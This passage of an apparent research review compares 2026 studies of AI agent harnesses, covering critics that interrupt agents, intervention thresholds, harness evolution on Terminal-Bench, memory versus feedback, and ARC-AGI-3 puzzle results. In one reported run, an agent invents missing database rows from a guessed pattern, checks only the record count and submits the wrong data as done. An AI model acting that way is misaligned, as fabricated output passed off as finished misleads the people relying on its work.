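| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
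| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On the first two benchmarks, no version of the critic beat leaving the agent alone, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 points. The critic helped a little on ALFWorld, where agents nearly always failed, so there were few successful runs to disrupt. The best result there, a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B, was close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

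In the runs that failed because of the critic, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps without it. In one run, the question was which star of "Roseanne" appears in Scream 2. The agent had the answer immediately, but the critic interrupted. The agent then began a search, was interrupted again, and ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

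The critic interrupted good runs despite its high AUROC, because AUROC measures how well the scores rank runs, while the harness acts on every score above a threshold. In one batch of 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B failed 42 without the critic, yet the critic intervened at least three times on 78. It therefore intervened that often on at least 36 of the 58 questions that the model had answered correctly without it. The critic's test data came from only 21 tasks, so some of its accuracy may reflect how hard those tasks were.

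Adjusting the critic's threshold didn't solve the problem. The best of six thresholds gave Qwen-3-8B a 54% success rate, still below the 57% it reached without the critic. Random interruptions at the critic's usual rate gave 49%, which suggests that much of the harm comes from interrupting the agent. More elaborate feedback didn't reliably help either. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation for each warning, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

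Vasudev and colleagues also estimated how much a perfect critic could help, counting only interventions on runs that would otherwise fail. On HotpotQA, such a critic would raise success by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would add 6.7 to 11.0 points. Both methods require knowing the outcome in advance, so neither is possible in practice, but the comparison suggests that choosing between finished runs has more potential than interrupting one.

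Their advice is to try an intervention on 50 to 100 tasks before using it, running each task with and without it. They apply the inequality to all runs instead of only the flagged ones, with p as the agent's overall failure rate, and rewrite it as

p > d/(r + d).

In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. The intervention recovered about 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes, so it should help only if the agent fails more than 0.56/0.68, or about 82%, of the time. The agent's failure rate was above that threshold, so the rule correctly predicted a gain. However, the 56% figure comes from very few runs, because the agent seldom succeeded.

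The rule also fits the batch of 100 HotpotQA questions. The intervention recovered 7 of the 42 failures and spoiled 11 of the 58 successes, which gives a threshold of about 53%. The failure rate was only 42%, so the rule predicts a loss, and success fell by four points. The paper's pooled counts for HotpotQA and GAIA are harder to accept because they conflict with its success rates. The counts for GLM-4.7 are 58 recoveries and 13 spoiled runs, which would be a clear gain, but its success rate did not rise on either benchmark. The falls in success are therefore better evidence than the pooled estimates of r and d.

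### Choosing when to step in

A monitor can do less harm by leaving alone the errors that the agent will probably fix. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor, ReCoF, that reads up to five steps ending at an error and estimates whether the agent will recover. When it predicted no recovery, it was right about 70% of the time for each of the three agents they tested. It found between 59% and 75% of the errors that stayed unresolved. But annotators had already located the errors, and a monitor in use would have to find them itself. Duan and colleagues also didn't test whether intervening based on these predictions would raise task success.

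*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) applies a similar approach to coding agents. Its monitor should let the agent take even an imperfect action unless it has reason to expect that intervening would lead to a better outcome. The monitor's training examples come from hindsight judgements of finished runs. Each run shows only what happened after one choice, so nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out.

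In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) directly measured the results of alternative actions. They copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted kind of action from each: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The agent then continued by itself to the end. They used the 3,115 outcomes to train a controller that chose the kind of action at each step, while the agent's own model filled in the details.

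The training data show only the effect of a single intervention, not what happens when the controller overrides the agent repeatedly. The team therefore added a rule that returns control to the agent for the rest of the run once the controller has proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. Of five rules for limiting interventions, only this one still gave a gain after the team reweighted the results by task type. With Qwen3-4B, the system raised the benchmark's overall score by up to 0.0575.

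A better repair also makes it worthwhile to act on weaker alarms. In one test, *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) replaced its usual intervention, in which the model checked its own answer, with a check that always produced the right answer. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −0.5, and using the check deducts 0.1. If p is the chance that continuing gives a wrong answer, continuing scores 1 − 1.5p on average and intervening scores 0.9, so intervening is better whenever p exceeds 1/15, or about 7%. On school maths problems, the perfect check multiplied the gain from intervening by 4.5, which suggests that poor repairs had been the main limit. On HotpotQA, the gain barely changed. The researchers also retrained the controllers for this test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better repairs.

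## Experiments comparing richer feedback with more memory

Some experiments keep the model fixed and change the harness, which comes closest to directly testing whether sensing depth limits performance. Most of them change more than the agent's observations, so the useful evidence comes from particular comparisons within each study.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparisons. In harness evolution, one agent repeatedly rewrites a second agent's harness after reading records of its runs. The paper compares this with giving the second agent more attempts.

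### Five attempts at each terminal task

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, such as recovering a damaged database. Unit tests check whether the agent succeeded. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and allowed each method five attempts per task.

In parallel sampling, the agent makes five separate attempts. In sequential refinement, it reads a summary of its last attempt before making the next. In harness evolution, a second agent revises one harness for all the tasks after each round, while in harness scaling it revises a separate harness for each task. The team ran all four methods with and without the benchmark's tests. Without the tests, the model chose the best of the parallel attempts, and the other methods used their latest attempt or harness. The table gives average success rates for the three models.

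| Method | Without tests | With tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | not applicable |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Parallel sampling uses the tests only to choose among finished attempts, and the agent never reads the results. The rise from 72.3% to 82.0% therefore comes entirely from better selection. In roughly one task in ten, the agent had produced a correct solution but picked a wrong one. Better detection helps a lot here, but this doesn't show that the agent needed richer feedback while working.

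In sequential refinement, the agent also learns whether its last attempt passed the tests, and can change its approach. It solved 87.1% of tasks, compared with 82.0% for parallel sampling, counting a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The 76.9% figure appears to be an average over attempts, so it isn't comparable with the 82.0%. Telling the agent its test results therefore seems to add about 5 points beyond the gain from selection. The improvement appeared with all three models, ranging from 3.5 points for GPT-5.4 mini to 6.2 for GPT-5.4. Some of it may come from remembering the last attempt, but when the agent had that memory and no test results, it scored only 1.1 points more than with a single attempt.

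These figures are upper limits on what testing could achieve in real work. The same tests selected and scored the answers, so the selection could not be wrong. An operator's own tests would sometimes pass a bad solution.

The team also doubled the budget to ten attempts for Claude Opus 4.6. The extra attempts helped parallel sampling only when external tests could identify a good one. Its result rose from 84.8% to 88.7% with tests but was no better without them, at 73.6% compared with 74.7% for five attempts.

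Feedback that the model generated for itself could also lower its success rate. Without tests, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 75.3% of tasks with one attempt, 73.0% with sequential refinement and 69.7% with harness evolution. The summaries contained only information already in the traces, so they gave the model more to read but no new evidence about whether its work was correct.

### Memory, tools and checks on the same tasks

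The harness evolution method in that study comes from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which had reported a clear gain from it. The initial harness gave the agent only a shell for running commands. After each round of tasks, one agent read the traces and wrote reports on why runs had failed. Another used the reports to edit the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. The next round tested those predictions, and the system reversed edits that hadn't worked. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%.

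One task shows how weak checking can hide a failure. The agent had to recover a database from a damaged log. In one run, it invented the missing rows by assuming that each value was 100 times the row's number. It then confirmed that the output had the right number of records, 11, and submitted it with the wrong contents. The editing agent added rules to avoid guessing from a few examples and to check everything the real test would check. With these rules, the agent reread the task, recovered the actual data and passed on both attempts.

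Lin and colleagues then added each part of the evolved harness separately to the original one.

| Added to the original harness | All 89 tasks | The 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| Middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| System prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The memory held 12 lessons from earlier failures. The new tools were mainly a larger shell program that took hints about the task's requirements from files near each command and showed them to the agent. The middleware, code that runs between the model and its tools, forced a final check before the agent could finish. The tools and middleware are closer to sensing than memory is, but memory did better than either.

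However, the lead is small. With two attempts at each task, the agent succeeded in 134 of 178 attempts with memory and 130 with the tools. The gains from memory, tools and middleware, each tested separately, add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts encouraged the same final checks, so the combined agent used up turns repeating them. On the hard tasks, the tools lowered success, which the paper attributes to a built-in guard that ended work too early.

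The paper argues that harness evolution is limited by how much the editing agent can observe, not by how capable it is. Its experiments don't test this, because the team never removed the failure reports while keeping the rest of the system. The editing agent's predictions give some indirect support. About 34% of the tasks it expected to fix did start passing, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. It was much worse at predicting damage. About 12% of the tasks it marked as at risk went on to fail, compared with 5.6% for random guesses. The reports explained past failures but gave the agent little information about what an edit might break.

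Wang and colleagues also tested whether the gains carry over to new tasks. They evolved a harness on 45 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, chose the best version on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved harness. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Lin and colleagues also found little difference in success rate when they tested their own harness on a different benchmark of 500 software repairs. The evolved harness scored 75.6% and the original 75.2%, a difference of two repairs, though the evolved one used 12% fewer tokens.

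Wang and colleagues think many of the edits recorded fixes for particular tasks instead of general strategies. They also suggest that Terminal-Bench scores do not depend much on the harness, because a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that the models can solve. A shell already lets an agent read files, run programs and write its own tests, so a better harness may have little information to add apart from the hidden tests.

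### Games without instructions

Wang and colleagues turned to ARC-AGI-3 to find tasks where the harness matters more. It is a set of puzzle games, each with several levels and no stated rules or goal. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and has to work out how to win from its own moves. The benchmark's makers tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people need, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

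An agent's score on a level it completes is

min(1.15, (human actions ÷ agent actions)²),

and later levels count for more in the score for a game. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 0.25 on that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01. Only moves in the game count. The agent can study the picture or run calculations as often as it likes without losing points.

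The team used the 25 public games and allowed up to 2,000 actions in each. They built on VISTA, a harness that shows the game as images, stores past images exactly and has tools for inspecting them. Normally, the agent also keeps two files of notes, one on the whole game and one on the current level. The team tested VISTA without the notes, with them, and in an extended version in which the agent could also write its own tools, skills (reusable instructions) and hooks (rules that run automatically after certain events). They also ran the models in their makers' ordinary coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. The table adds up the levels from the results for individual games.

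| Setup | Claude Opus 4.8: score | Claude Opus 4.8: levels out of 183 | GPT-5.6 Terra: score | GPT-5.6 Terra: levels out of 183 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding tool | 44.3 | 106 | 4.6 | 27 |
| VISTA without notes | 43.3 | 112 | 21.1 | 88 |
| VISTA with notes | 59.3 | 136 | 25.9 | 114 |
| Full harness | 77.5 | 154 | 38.2 | 121 |

Notes raised Claude's score by 16.0 points, and the extra parts of the full harness raised it by another 18.2. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the gains were 4.8 and 12.3 points. Being able to write tools and skills therefore raised scores more than memory did, especially for GPT-5.6 Terra.

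GPT-5.6 Terra completed 26 more levels with notes and only 7 more after that with the full harness, five of them in a single game. For this model, memory did more to increase the number of levels completed, while the full harness mainly reduced the number of actions. Claude gained 24 levels from notes and 18 from the full harness.

The comparison between the first two rows comes closest to testing a change in what the agent can see without also giving it notes. GPT-5.6 Terra completed 61 more levels with VISTA's images and inspection tools than with Codex, its largest gain in the table. Claude completed only six more, and its score fell slightly. But VISTA also stores old images and keeps long sessions going when the context window fills up, so the comparison changes memory as well.

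The averages depend heavily on a few games. Four games account for about 70% of Claude's gain when it moved from notes to the full harness, and two account for about 62% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. The paper reports one score per game and setup, and some differences look like luck. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 71.8 in one game without notes, 8.8 with notes and 100 with the full harness.

### The wheel game

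The game in which GPT-5.6 Terra completed five extra levels has the code name tr87. In it, the agent must turn wheels to select symbols that match a set of targets. With notes alone, GPT-5.6 Terra completed the first of six levels but got stuck on the second, where it used 1,320 of the run's 1,415 actions. With the full harness, it completed the second level in 32 actions and the whole game in 256.

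The agent with notes had misread the picture. It described the symbols as seven squares wide when they were five, and could not compare them reliably. It therefore tried combinations of wheel positions and wrote down the ones that failed. With seven wheels and seven positions each, there are

7⁷ = 823,543

combinations, far more than it could try in 2,000 actions. Its notes were a careful record of a search that had almost no chance of succeeding.

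The agent with the full harness wrote a tool that extracted each symbol as a grid of black and white cells. Another tool compared the symbols, ignoring rotation and reflection. It produced all eight rotated and mirrored versions of a symbol, wrote each as a string of zeros and ones, and kept the string that came first when sorted. Two symbols matched if the tool kept the same string for both. For example, a two-by-two symbol with one black cell has four distinct versions, 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, so the tool keeps 0001 whichever way the symbol is turned.

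A third tool applied this comparison to every wheel and reported which ones were correct, whereas the game had given the agent only one verdict on all seven wheels together. When a task has many parts, feedback on each part can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to search. An agent that can judge each wheel separately has to consider at most seven positions per wheel, or 49 in total, instead of 823,543 combinations.

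The tool's verdicts came from the agent's own theory of the game, so they were no more independent than a unit test that an agent writes for its own code. If symbols had needed the same orientation to match, the tool would have approved wrong answers. The end of the level confirmed that the theory was right.

### Whether sensing was the limit

Wang and colleagues describe the difficulty in this game as perceptual and write that the tools fixed it. They say the harness with notes offered no way to inspect pixels with a program. But they also describe a VISTA tool called read_pixels, which was available even in the version without notes. The agent could apparently obtain the pixel values but not run its own code on them.

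The new tools therefore added no evidence about the game. They computed their output from an image the agent already had, so by Blackwell's result an ideal agent would have gained nothing from them. GPT-5.6 Terra, however, was far from ideal at reading images. Of the four links from error to repair, the signal was already available, and the tools helped the agent recognise what it meant. Claude Opus 4.8 needed the tools less here. It completed five of the six levels with notes alone and also five in ordinary Claude Code.

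In other games, the tools replaced reasoning that the model did slowly or badly, so their benefit is not evidence that it lacked information. In a sliding-tile puzzle called lp85, Claude wrote a program that searched for the shortest sequence of moves. It finished the last level in 20 actions, compared with 133 when it had only notes. Both versions scored 100 on the game, because both needed fewer actions than people did. In a maze called ls20, Claude wrote planners that predicted where moving objects would be.

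One part of the maze run was closer to sensing. Claude wrote a hook that reported blocked moves, and it fired three times. The harness ran this check without the agent asking, much as Springdrift puts its status block into every prompt. But agents almost never wrote hooks. Claude averaged 0.2 per game and GPT-5.6 Terra close to none, so hooks can't explain much of the overall gain.

The agents also had the same limit on game actions, but calls to their own tools did not count toward it. Claude used or edited its notes, tools and other parts of the harness about 169 times per game with the full harness, compared with 24 times in the version with notes. GPT-5.6 Terra did so 260 times, compared with 35. Some of the improvement may come from this additional work. The team also never tested tools without notes, so it is unclear how much each would add alone.

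Results with stronger models suggest that agents don't need to write such tools to win these games. *VISTA* (2026) reports that when the agent could keep notes but not write tools or skills, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on every public game and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99. Since a better model could match or beat human efficiency with the same images, the observations VISTA provides were sufficient. Claude Opus 4.8 was therefore limited at least partly by its ability to use them.

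The harness still matters greatly for strong models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in an earlier test without a specialised harness, and 95.35% with their harness, Schema. Schema gives the agent the exact colour number of every cell instead of an image. The agent also writes a program that models the game and plans with that program.

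Schema and VISTA present the board differently and reach similar scores with GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither exact numbers nor images seems essential for that model. If a game scored below 80, however, Schema played it again with more reasoning and counted the better score, which helped its result. A third system, from NVIDIA (2026), also reached 100% with Claude Opus 5. It follows VISTA's approach of interacting directly with the game, without an explicit model of it, but uses a different agent. None of these comparisons changes only the observations, and near-perfect scores leave little room to measure what one more signal would add.

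### Scores, summaries and full traces

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of feedback detail. Its system also evolves harnesses, but its editing agent can search the complete files of every earlier version, including the code, the scores, and the traces of prompts, tool calls and outputs. In the largest setting, testing one version produced up to 10 million tokens of these records, so the agent searches for what it needs instead of reading everything.

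The team used text classification to test how much this detail matters. A fixed model saw labelled examples one at a time, and the harness decided what to store and show it later. In one of the three datasets, the task is to name the criminal charge that fits a case description. The editing agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, always had the code and scores of earlier versions. In one condition it had nothing else, in another it also had model-written summaries, and in the third it had the full traces.

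| Feedback to the editing agent | Median accuracy of its harnesses | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

With full traces, the median harness was better than the best one from either of the other conditions. A trace can show why a harness scored badly. Summaries barely changed the median, and the best result was 2.6 points lower with them than without.

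Lee and colleagues suggest that summarising removes details needed for diagnosis, which would explain why the summaries didn't help. It doesn't fully explain why performance dropped, because the agent still had the code and scores and could have ignored the summaries. The summaries may have pointed it to the wrong causes. The drop could also be due to chance, since the comparison uses only the best harness from each condition.

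These accuracies come from the examples that guided the search, so they may overstate the benefit on new ones. The team also tested its chosen harness on separate examples, where it scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best harness designed by people. On nine new datasets, it had the highest average, 73.1% compared with 70.2%. This is better evidence of transfer than the Terminal-Bench studies provide, but the paper doesn't report results on new examples for the harnesses developed from scores or summaries. Access to traces also gave the editing agent much more to read, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

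The result seems to conflict with Dubey's experiment on repair, where giving the agent values as well as the name of the failed check brought no further gain. But Dubey's agent only had to correct one answer, and it could tell from the name of the check which part to redo. The editing agent had to find out why a whole design produced wrong answers and then change it, and a score didn't give it enough information to do that. How much detail is useful probably depends on how much of the diagnosis the agent has to do itself.

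How much feedback helps also depends on the model that reads it. Lee and colleagues think their approach became practical only in early 2026, when coding agents improved. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve harnesses with a limited number of evaluations, likewise finds that newer models generally do better.

### More memory with the same feedback

The opposite experiment keeps the feedback fixed and gives the agent more ways to retain what it learns. Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on EdgeBench, where an agent writes a program to play a complex game and submits it for scoring. The agent received the same kinds of scores and had 12 hours to improve the program in both conditions, but in one condition a second agent also revised the harness at regular intervals, mostly by editing the memory.

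These revisions raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Claude improved on four of the five games and GPT-5.4 on three. Besides keeping notes, the second agent diagnosed failures and pointed out details that the first had missed. The 12 hours included time spent editing the harness, which makes this comparison fairer than the one on ARC-AGI-3.

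Memory was less reliable in a trading simulation that Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built for *Beyond Endpoint Performance*. They kept the model and tools fixed and let only the agent's memories or skills change. After each learning episode, they froze a copy of what the agent had stored and tested it on unseen episodes. They compared the results with those of an otherwise identical agent that stored nothing.

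On new episodes similar to the ones it had learned from, the agent beat the baseline with seven of the nine methods tested. When the market data were presented differently or the opponents changed, it beat the baseline with only four. One method that stored individual experiences did worse than no memory in both tests. No method reliably replaced a rule after a market change made it wrong.

The main obstacle was choosing which updates to keep. The agents often wrote candidate updates that would have raised performance considerably on unseen episodes, but the ones they selected helped much less. Models had the same problem in parallel sampling, where they produced correct solutions but failed to pick them. In both cases, judging the options more accurately would have improved results without more memory.

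In the trading study, the researchers also switched off the agent's stored material at test time and left everything else unchanged. This removed most of the gain from the most successful method. A similar experiment on sensing could switch an order lookup on and off while holding the model, memory and total number of tokens constant. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) treats the quality of feedback and the number of attempts agents can make as the two limits on how far they can improve themselves. The survey notes that comparisons with matched budgets could test its conclusions but are still missing.
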